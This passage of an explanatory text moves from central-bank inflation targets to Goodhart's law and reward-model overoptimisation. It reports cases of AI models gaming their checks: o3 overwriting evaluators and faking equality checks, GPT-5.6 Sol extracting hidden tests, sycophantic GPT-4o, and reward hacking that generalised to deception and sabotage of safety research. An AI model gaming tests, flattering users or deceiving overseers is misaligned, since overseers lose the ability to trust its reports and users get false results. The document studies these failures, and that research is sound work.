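The choice of index also affects how badly the Riksbank appears to have missed its target. Lars Svensson, who had proposed inflation forecast targeting in the 1990s, sat on the Executive Board from 2007 to 2013 and repeatedly argued for lower interest rates. *The Possible Unemployment Cost of Average Inflation below a Credible Target* (2015) covers the years from 1997 to 2011, when CPI inflation averaged 0.6 percentage points below the target while people's expectations stayed close to 2%. Svensson estimated that unemployment was about 0.8 percentage points higher on average than it would have been with inflation on target.

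His reasoning fits the equation used for the Lucas critique. If people expect 2% inflation and agree wages accordingly, but prices rise by only 1.4%, real wage costs are higher than anyone intended and employers hire fewer people. With $\pi^e - \pi = 0.6$ and extra unemployment of 0.8, $b$ is about 1.3.

Normally expectations would catch up with inflation and the extra unemployment would disappear. Svensson argues that expectations did not catch up because people trusted the target. If the Riksbank had delivered the 2% inflation that people expected, they would have had no reason to change their expectations, so he was not proposing to exploit their trust, which Lucas had warned against.

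The estimate of the harm would be too high if unions and employers acted on lower inflation expectations than the measured ones. It is hard to believe that they would misjudge inflation in the same direction for fifteen years without noticing. If they had begun to plan for 1.4%, the gap between expected and actual inflation would have been close to zero, and so would the harm.

The estimate is also uncertain because Swedish interest rates fell over the period. This reduced mortgage interest costs and so pulled CPI inflation down, for reasons that had little to do with what employers could charge for their products. If this effect accounted for half of the shortfall, the same value of $b$ would give 0.4 points of extra unemployment instead of 0.8. Part of the shortfall may also have come from unforeseeable shocks, in which case the extra unemployment was real but the Riksbank was not to blame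 for all of it.

Svensson's opponents on the board defended higher interest rates by arguing that lower ones would encourage households to take on too much debt. He replied that low inflation increases the real burden of existing debts. After fifteen years of inflation 0.6 percentage points below target, prices are nearly 9% lower than borrowers had reason to expect, while the amount they owe is the same.

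## Why optimising a proxy separates it from the objective

The Bank of Canada's M1 target failed because banks and their customers changed what they kept in M1. A reward model can fail even if nobody changes their habits, because a developer who searches hard enough for high scores will find answers whose scores are wrong. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a controller selects for high or on-target values of a proxy, and it can separate the proxy from the objective in several ways.

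### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's 1975 remark about monetary control has become a label for many different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four kinds.

In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the objective plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will tend to be good players, but not as good as one would expect from their height. In the extremal kind, selection leads to unusual cases in which the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a storm at the top of its scale can do more damage than one would expect from the reading.

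In the causal kind, the controller's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the objective. A teacher who raises students' marks doesn't change what they have learned. In the adversarial kind, other people break the link in pursuit of their own goals. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

The heart drugs in the CAST trial were a causal case, because they suppressed extra heartbeats but harmed patients through some other mechanism. Canada's M1 target was also a causal case if the Bank of Canada's interest rate rises drove money out of M1, and an adversarial one if commercial banks moved deposits to keep measured M1 down.

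Selecting on a proxy is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects, but causal effects occur only when someone intervenes in the system. A central bank aims for a particular value, so it rarely pushes its proxy to an extreme, and its problems are mostly causal or adversarial. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, so it is exposed to regressional and extremal effects from the start.

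### Choosing the best of a hundred answers

Suppose a language model writes 100 answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward score. This is best-of-$n$ selection, with $n = 100$. Let the score be

$$U = V + X,$$

where $V$ is the answer's true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. Assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

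The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.55. To find the quality behind it, use

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u.$$

With equal variances, half of the chosen answer's score is quality and half is error on average, so its expected quality is only 1.77. A developer who could choose by $V$ directly would get 2.51.

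With 10,000 answers, the winning answer has an average score of 5.45 and an average quality of 2.72. The gap between score and quality has grown from 1.77 to 2.72, but the answer is still better than before. In this model, selecting from more answers always helps, and a developer who knows the two variances can correct the score by halving it. Regressional effects like this make the winning score overstate quality, but they can't explain why a model would get worse as its score rises.

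### Errors with heavy tails

The result depends on how rare large errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally, if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

Financial returns are a familiar example. The normal distribution has a light tail.

If quality and error are both normal, an answer is much more likely to get a score of 10 from two fairly unusual values than from one extraordinary value. A quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 10.

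Now suppose the probability density of large errors is inversely proportional to the fourth power of their size. An error of 10 is then only 16 times rarer than an error of 5, while a quality of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than a quality of 0. The average answer, with a quality of 0 and an error of 10, is therefore about 17,000 times as likely as the excellent answer, with a quality of 5 and an error of 5.

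The expected quality can be worked out too. When $V$ is normal with variance 1 and $p(u)$ is the density of the score,

$$E[V \mid U = u] = -\frac{p'(u)}{p(u)}.$$

For large scores, $p(u)$ falls as $u^{-4}$, so the expected quality is about $4/u$. This gives an expected quality of 0.2 at a score of 20, compared with 10 when the errors are normal, and 0.04 at a score of 100. Selecting for higher scores improves the answers at first, but past a certain point it brings them back towards average.

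Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. If the error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail, and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid U \ge t] = E[V].$$

Extreme selection therefore does no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

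The reassuring result for light-tailed errors requires the error to be independent of quality. It is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality $V$ is normal with variance 1, and the error has variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from answers in that range with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected quality as 0, but direct calculation gives 1, because answers with $V$ near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. Under either limit, expected quality stops improving even though the error has no heavy tail.

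They also tested two open reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because the tests measured $U$ and not $X$. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, quality should never fall under optimisation, but developers do see it fall.

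### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring that fall requires judging the true quality of many answers at many levels of optimisation pressure. To avoid the cost of human judges, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the better one. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

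They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Here $Q(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, and $P(y)$ is the probability after optimisation. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. If the optimised model always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats.

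For best-of-$n$ selection, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence as

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes as an upper bound. It is 3.6 nats for $n = 100$ and only 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

Their curves use the square root of the divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. This choice makes sense for best-of-$n$ selection because the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows roughly like $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. A reward that behaved like the normal example would therefore rise roughly in a straight line with $d$. The gold score did so at first and then bent down. With the starting model's score set to zero, the formula that fitted best-of-$n$ was

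$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of $d$ and $\beta$ is how quickly the gain is lost. Setting the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero puts the peak at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers. It returns to zero at $d = 5$, which would take roughly 200 billion answers. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak score and the value of $d$ at which it occurs.

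For reinforcement learning the fitted formula was

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. It cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error, so the best evidence for them is how well they predict new data. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they later tested it up to 60,000. Proxies with more parameters had a smaller $\beta$, which made the decline slower. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, whatever their size. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence, though they tested only two sizes.

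Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ selection to achieve the same gain. A limit of 10 nats may therefore be too loose for best-of-$n$ selection and too tight for reinforcement learning. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

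They attributed part of the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional effects and most of $\beta$ to extremal ones. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial effects and warned that more capable models might not follow the same curves.

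The gold model supplies the judgements that the proxy learns from, so the experiment also cannot detect a gap between what human judges choose and what the developer wants. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) likewise used a large reward model as the true reward in one experiment, and found that a language model could hack even this reward model under enough optimisation pressure.

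### Later tests of the curve

Some newer methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as measured by GPT-4's preferences, rose and fell in the same way with these methods. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the decline is better established than the logarithm in the formula. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Some of the learned mathematics checkers that Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested in 2025 also failed once a model was trained against them.

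More comparisons improved the results in the 2022 experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

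Their theory treats the quality of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

A model's improvement is limited separately by how far it moves from its starting point and by how much information the comparisons contain about which answers are good. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The authors advise letting $K$ grow with the logarithm of $M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats.

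The experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, the plain logarithm fitted that proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root of the logarithm fitted better by a statistically significant margin. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse throughout.

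Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written. They did not train a language model against the proxies, so their advice about $K$ remains untested for reinforcement learning.

### Why no useful proxy is safe for every behaviour

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one behaviour to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such switch exists, they are unhackable. A developer might hope to find an unhackable proxy, because no amount of optimisation could turn it against the objective.

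They proved that, over all possible behaviours, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every behaviour the same value. Adding the potential-based terms of Ng, Harada and Russell to the true reward produces an unhackable proxy, since they leave the ranking unchanged.

The proof is short if a controller can choose between whole behaviours at random. If $U$ and $V$ never disagree about the direction of a change, some behaviour is best on both and another is worst on both. We can then rescale each measure so that the worst behaviour scores 0 and the best scores 1.

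Flipping a coin between the best and the worst behaviour averages 0.5 on both $U$ and $V$. If a third behaviour had $U = 0.7$ and $V = 0.3$, switching to it from the coin flip would raise $U$ and lower $V$, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works whenever a behaviour's $U$ and $V$ differ, so they must always be equal. Skalse and colleagues also proved the harder case in which the choice of each action depends only on the current situation.

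Whether a proxy is hackable depends greatly on whether behaviour can be randomised. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, with no randomising, this proxy is unhackable. More generally, any finite set of behaviours that are not all effectively the same has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

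But the guarantee fails if the robot can decide by chance. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 on the proxy and 1 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, is worth 0.5 on both. Switching from the first routine to the second raises the proxy but halves the value to the owner.

Language models sample their words at random, so this assumption is realistic for them. The guarantee still fails if we consider only behaviours that score near the top of the proxy, or only those that nearly always choose the same action.

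However, the definition is much stricter than ordinary safety requires. A robot that fully optimised the proxy would clean the attic and the bedroom every time, giving the owner at least 2 out of 3. The pair is still hackable because any reversal counts, however small or unlikely, and one occurs in a switch between two poor routines that training might never make. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that even a dishwashing reward counts as hackable if some behaviour neglects the dishes but solves climate change.

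They accept that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, yet conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized". That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows only that no useful, imperfect proxy is safe in every way a developer might use it. Any guarantee therefore has to come from limiting the behaviours or the optimisation pressure.

### Defining a proxy by correlation

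Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition closer to how people choose proxies. It starts from a base behaviour, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that occur under the base behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a model optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base behaviour does.

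In one of their tests, a few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with the true reward under normal driving. When the researchers optimised for average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them could not join it.

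The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies such as the negative of the true reward, which is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition but which nobody would choose as a proxy. It still allows a proxy with a correlation of only 0.01, although few developers would rely on one.

The comparison with the base behaviour is also lenient. On the best-of-$n$ curve, quality starts to fall at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, but by this definition hacking begins only at $\alpha/\beta$, when all the gains have been lost. A developer would want to know much sooner. But the leniency makes it possible to prove that some useful proxies are safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the corrected rewards its method produces are not hackable under this definition.

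Laidlaw and colleagues also derived a guarantee that depends on how far the new behaviour departs from the base. Let $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ be the gains in proxy and true reward over the base, each in standard deviations. Then

$$\Delta V \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta U - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{P^2}{Q} - 1.$$

$Q$ is how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the base behaviour, and $P$ is how often it occurs after optimisation. With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 2 and $\chi^2 = 4$, the true reward must have risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 16, the lower limit is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. The guarantee also fails if the optimised behaviour includes any combination that never occurs under the base behaviour.

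### Penalties on KL divergence

Developers commonly limit the pressure in RLHF by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

$$E[U] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q).$$

The solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{U/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\lambda = 1$, if one answer scores 3 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 20. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

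The penalty works well in theory if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that under these conditions, if quality has no upper limit, it rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. Heavy-tailed errors reverse this result. Suppose one type of answer has a mistaken score of 10,000 and a starting probability of one in a billion. A model that gives such answers once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before raises its average score by 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, so the penalty hardly discourages this change, even though true quality has not improved.

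This is one possible high-scoring solution, and training may not find it. It was unattainable in one of the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They could not search all possible texts, though, and later reward models may have heavier tails.

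Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty made the model stop improving earlier on the same curve, much as if the developer had ended training sooner. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The $\chi^2$ divergence penalises rare answers much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the example with the mistaken score of 10,000, the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 1,000 and the KL divergence is 0.013. But the $\chi^2$ divergence also penalises excellent answers that the model rarely gave before.

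### Penalties on the states visited

In a long task, small changes in each action can add up. In one simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, a program gives insulin to people with diabetes, and its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the program gives slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stay close to the base behaviour, but the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in the actions therefore stays small despite the harm.

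Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised changes in how often the system reached each state, such as a given glucose level, and in what it did there. The table shows the true reward from their experiments, where higher is better. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Setting | Base behaviour | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
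|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, optimisation did great harm in all four settings. Penalising states and actions brought the glucose program most of the way to the performance of one trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, it achieved only a small part of the possible gain, because the proxy left out the political downsides of some decisions and the penalty kept the program near a mediocre base. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that gives a single answer, since the answer is the only action, but they could differ for an AI agent that uses tools over many steps.

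These results are the best case for every method, because the researchers tried several strengths of each penalty and reported the one that gave the highest true reward, which a developer can't normally observe. They also had to train a second network to estimate the divergence between states, whereas the KL penalty on actions can be computed directly from a language model's own probabilities. A KL penalty on states can also miss rare, enormous errors, so penalising states instead of actions doesn't remove the weakness to heavy tails.

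### Stopping early

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and stop training before the true objective starts to fall. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ curve, the true objective peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, but the developer needs measurements of the true objective, or a good audit measure, to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

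*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule in small simulated environments. The rule prevented the true reward from falling in every case, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. A developer who can't tell exactly where the decline begins has to stop well before the point where it might begin.

Waiting for an audit measure to fall is less wasteful if it falls gradually. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. A developer who checked only at long intervals could get a good reading at one check and find the model ruined at the next, and would then need a saved copy of the earlier weights.

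## Reward hacking in language model training

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Users who tried the update before its release had liked it, but it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and went back to an earlier version.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI wants ChatGPT's answers to be correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. No single score covers all of this, so the company trains on several reward signals and gives each a weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer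 because it agrees with them.

OpenAI believes the changes in the update weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In an invented example of how this can happen, a user plans to quit a job and live off day trading. A candid answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If user ratings have a tenth of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher, 0.90 to 0.62. If they have four tenths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.60. The order flips once user ratings have more than a third of the weight, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

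OpenAI blames the ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who rates an answer right after reading it can't yet know whether the advice was good.

The update generally did well on offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality) and did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI decided to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' impressions.

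The A/B test was a poor audit measure because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the source of the new reward. A model that has learned to please raters will tend to do well on both the test and the reward, whether or not its answers help anyone. The testers' unease was vague evidence, but it depended less on those ratings.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could tell something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

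Afterwards the company added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback. These changes count as re-anchoring because the objective stayed the same; the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

### A reward for sounding nerdy

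OpenAI trained its models for ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful, nerdy language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward tended to favour answers with metaphors about creatures, and the models began to mention goblins and gremlins far more often than anyone had intended.

OpenAI's tests did not catch this. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model spoke to them in an oddly familiar way, so staff looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word in their check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%.

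Staff found the first clue to the cause only after GPT-5.4 launched, when they saw which users were getting responses that mentioned goblins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in them as in other answers. Staff then compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

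The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that instruction. OpenAI thinks later training spread the habit by reusing some of the model's own answers as examples to imitate.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it also tended to use goblin metaphors. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

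The goblins did little harm, and they were easy to count, which helped OpenAI trace them to a single reward. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident medical advice, that habit could spread in the same way and would be much harder to notice.

### Cheating on programming tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how models got around automated checks of their code, even though such checks seem to be a safer proxy because they test whether the code works. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 model tasks in software and AI research. The objective was a real solution to each task, and the proxy was the score from METR's scoring program.

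On one task, o3 had to write very fast code for a graphics processor. Its code found the correct answer in the scorer's memory, returned it, and disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the running time. On another task, o3 changed how the software compared two results so that they always counted as equal. On a third, it replaced the function that evaluated its work with one that always reported success.

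The rate of reward hacking depended greatly on the tasks. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, which implies at least 30%, and o3 hacked in every run of one task. METR suggests that this is because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different software to run them.

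To find cheating on RE-Bench, METR staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, and where they found a hack, they read every run on that task. On HCAST, where many tasks are pass or fail, they had another language model flag suspicious runs and then reviewed those runs themselves.

METR compared the two methods on a set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found two of the hacks. The language model alone found two more, and the high scores alone revealed one. If the methods missed hacks independently, the estimated total would be $4 \times 3 / 2 = 6$, one more than the five they found. But these counts are very small, and both methods may miss the same subtle hacks. METR warned that its figures could be significant underestimates.

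Later work also supports using language models to find hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, compared a language model judge with two other ways of detecting hacks, extra hidden tests and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection very little.

o3 could often identify its own cheating. After it had planned the hack on the graphics processor task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted. METR also added various instructions to a task on which o3 hacked often, and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

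| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per row, a difference of ten percentage points is two runs, so the table gives no good evidence that any of the instructions helped. It does make it less likely that o3 hacked because of a simple misunderstanding, since it kept hacking after METR plainly told it not to.

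### Bugs in tests and what training does with them

One could object that many of these cases are just bugs. METR's scorer left the correct answer where o3's code could find it, and a more careful engineer would have hidden it. On this view, the cases show sloppy testing and reveal little about training.

The objection fits some cases well. A training bug rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tool, and the model began using its browser as a calculator and then behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI called this habit "calculator hacking". When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for the model's system card, a report on tests and risks published in June 2026, OpenAI looked for the habit again and did not find it.

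But a bug in a training reward does more damage than a bug in ordinary software, because training makes whatever earns the reward more common. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts exploit a flaw in a test and always pass, while 10% of its honest attempts pass. A simple training method keeps the attempts that passed and has the model imitate them. If $h$ is the share of attempts that are hacks and $s$ the pass rate of honest attempts, then one round of training changes the share to $h'$, where

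$$\frac{h'}{1-h'} = \frac{1}{s} \cdot \frac{h}{1-h}.$$

The share of hacks grows from 1% to 9% after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time instead, the share is only 1.4% after three rounds. The calculation assumes that honest attempts don't improve, and developers generally use more complicated methods. Still, it shows why a flaw matters most on tasks that the model usually fails. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not hack on standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions.

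There is some direct evidence that training has this effect. Rogero points to training runs by the Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's models, with and without a program that blocked hacks. When the team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, the models tried to get around this with other commands. He also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, on what o3 does when a person's instructions conflict with what the grader rewards. o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and more so as training went on.

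METR's results are harder to explain by bugs alone. METR does not train models, so o3 gained no reward from a high score in METR's tests. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat during training and carried the habit over to tasks that looked similar. In one of the programming tasks, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist, which no bug in that task could have taught it to do.

METR paid people more for better scores from the same flawed scorers, and it knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The comparison is imperfect because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so.

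Both sides are therefore partly right. Many hacks need a bug, and fixing it before training starts can prevent them. Once a model has learned to exploit the bug, fixing it may not be enough, because the model may look for others. The GPT-4o case did not need a bug. Users clicked the buttons as OpenAI had intended, but their ratings still rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### From reward hacking to other misconduct

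In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to hack in production training environments. The objective was a model that does its tasks properly, and the proxy was the reward in those environments. According to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased the rates of deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research.

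The goblin habit had spread to new conversations without changing, but Anthropic's model went from gaming a reward to kinds of misconduct much more serious than a wrong test result. A developer who sees a hackable test as a minor nuisance that only wastes some training could therefore be badly mistaken.

RLHF removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. If Anthropic had audited the model only with casual conversations, it would have concluded that RLHF had fixed the problem.

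A different approach, inoculation prompting, was more successful. The developer keeps the flawed reward but tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. Suppose the prompt asks for a program that sorts a list, and the model earns its reward by tampering with the test. Training then reinforces doing something the user did not want. If the prompt instead says that any way of passing the test is fine, the same tampering follows the instructions, so training no longer rewards disobedience. The developer can also still see where the test is weak.

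Inoculation prompting changes what else the model learns from being rewarded for the wrong behaviour. It doesn't repair the proxy, which still rewards that behaviour. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why it works and have found gaps in it, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one safeguard among several.

Inoculation prompting relies on the model learning to hack only when it has permission. This may fail, because the Nerdy reward also applied only under particular instructions, and the goblins still spread to conversations without them. A developer who uses inoculation prompting would therefore have to test the model on many kinds of tasks with the permission removed.

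### One model, three time horizons

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software.

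METR counts it as cheating if a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

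| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

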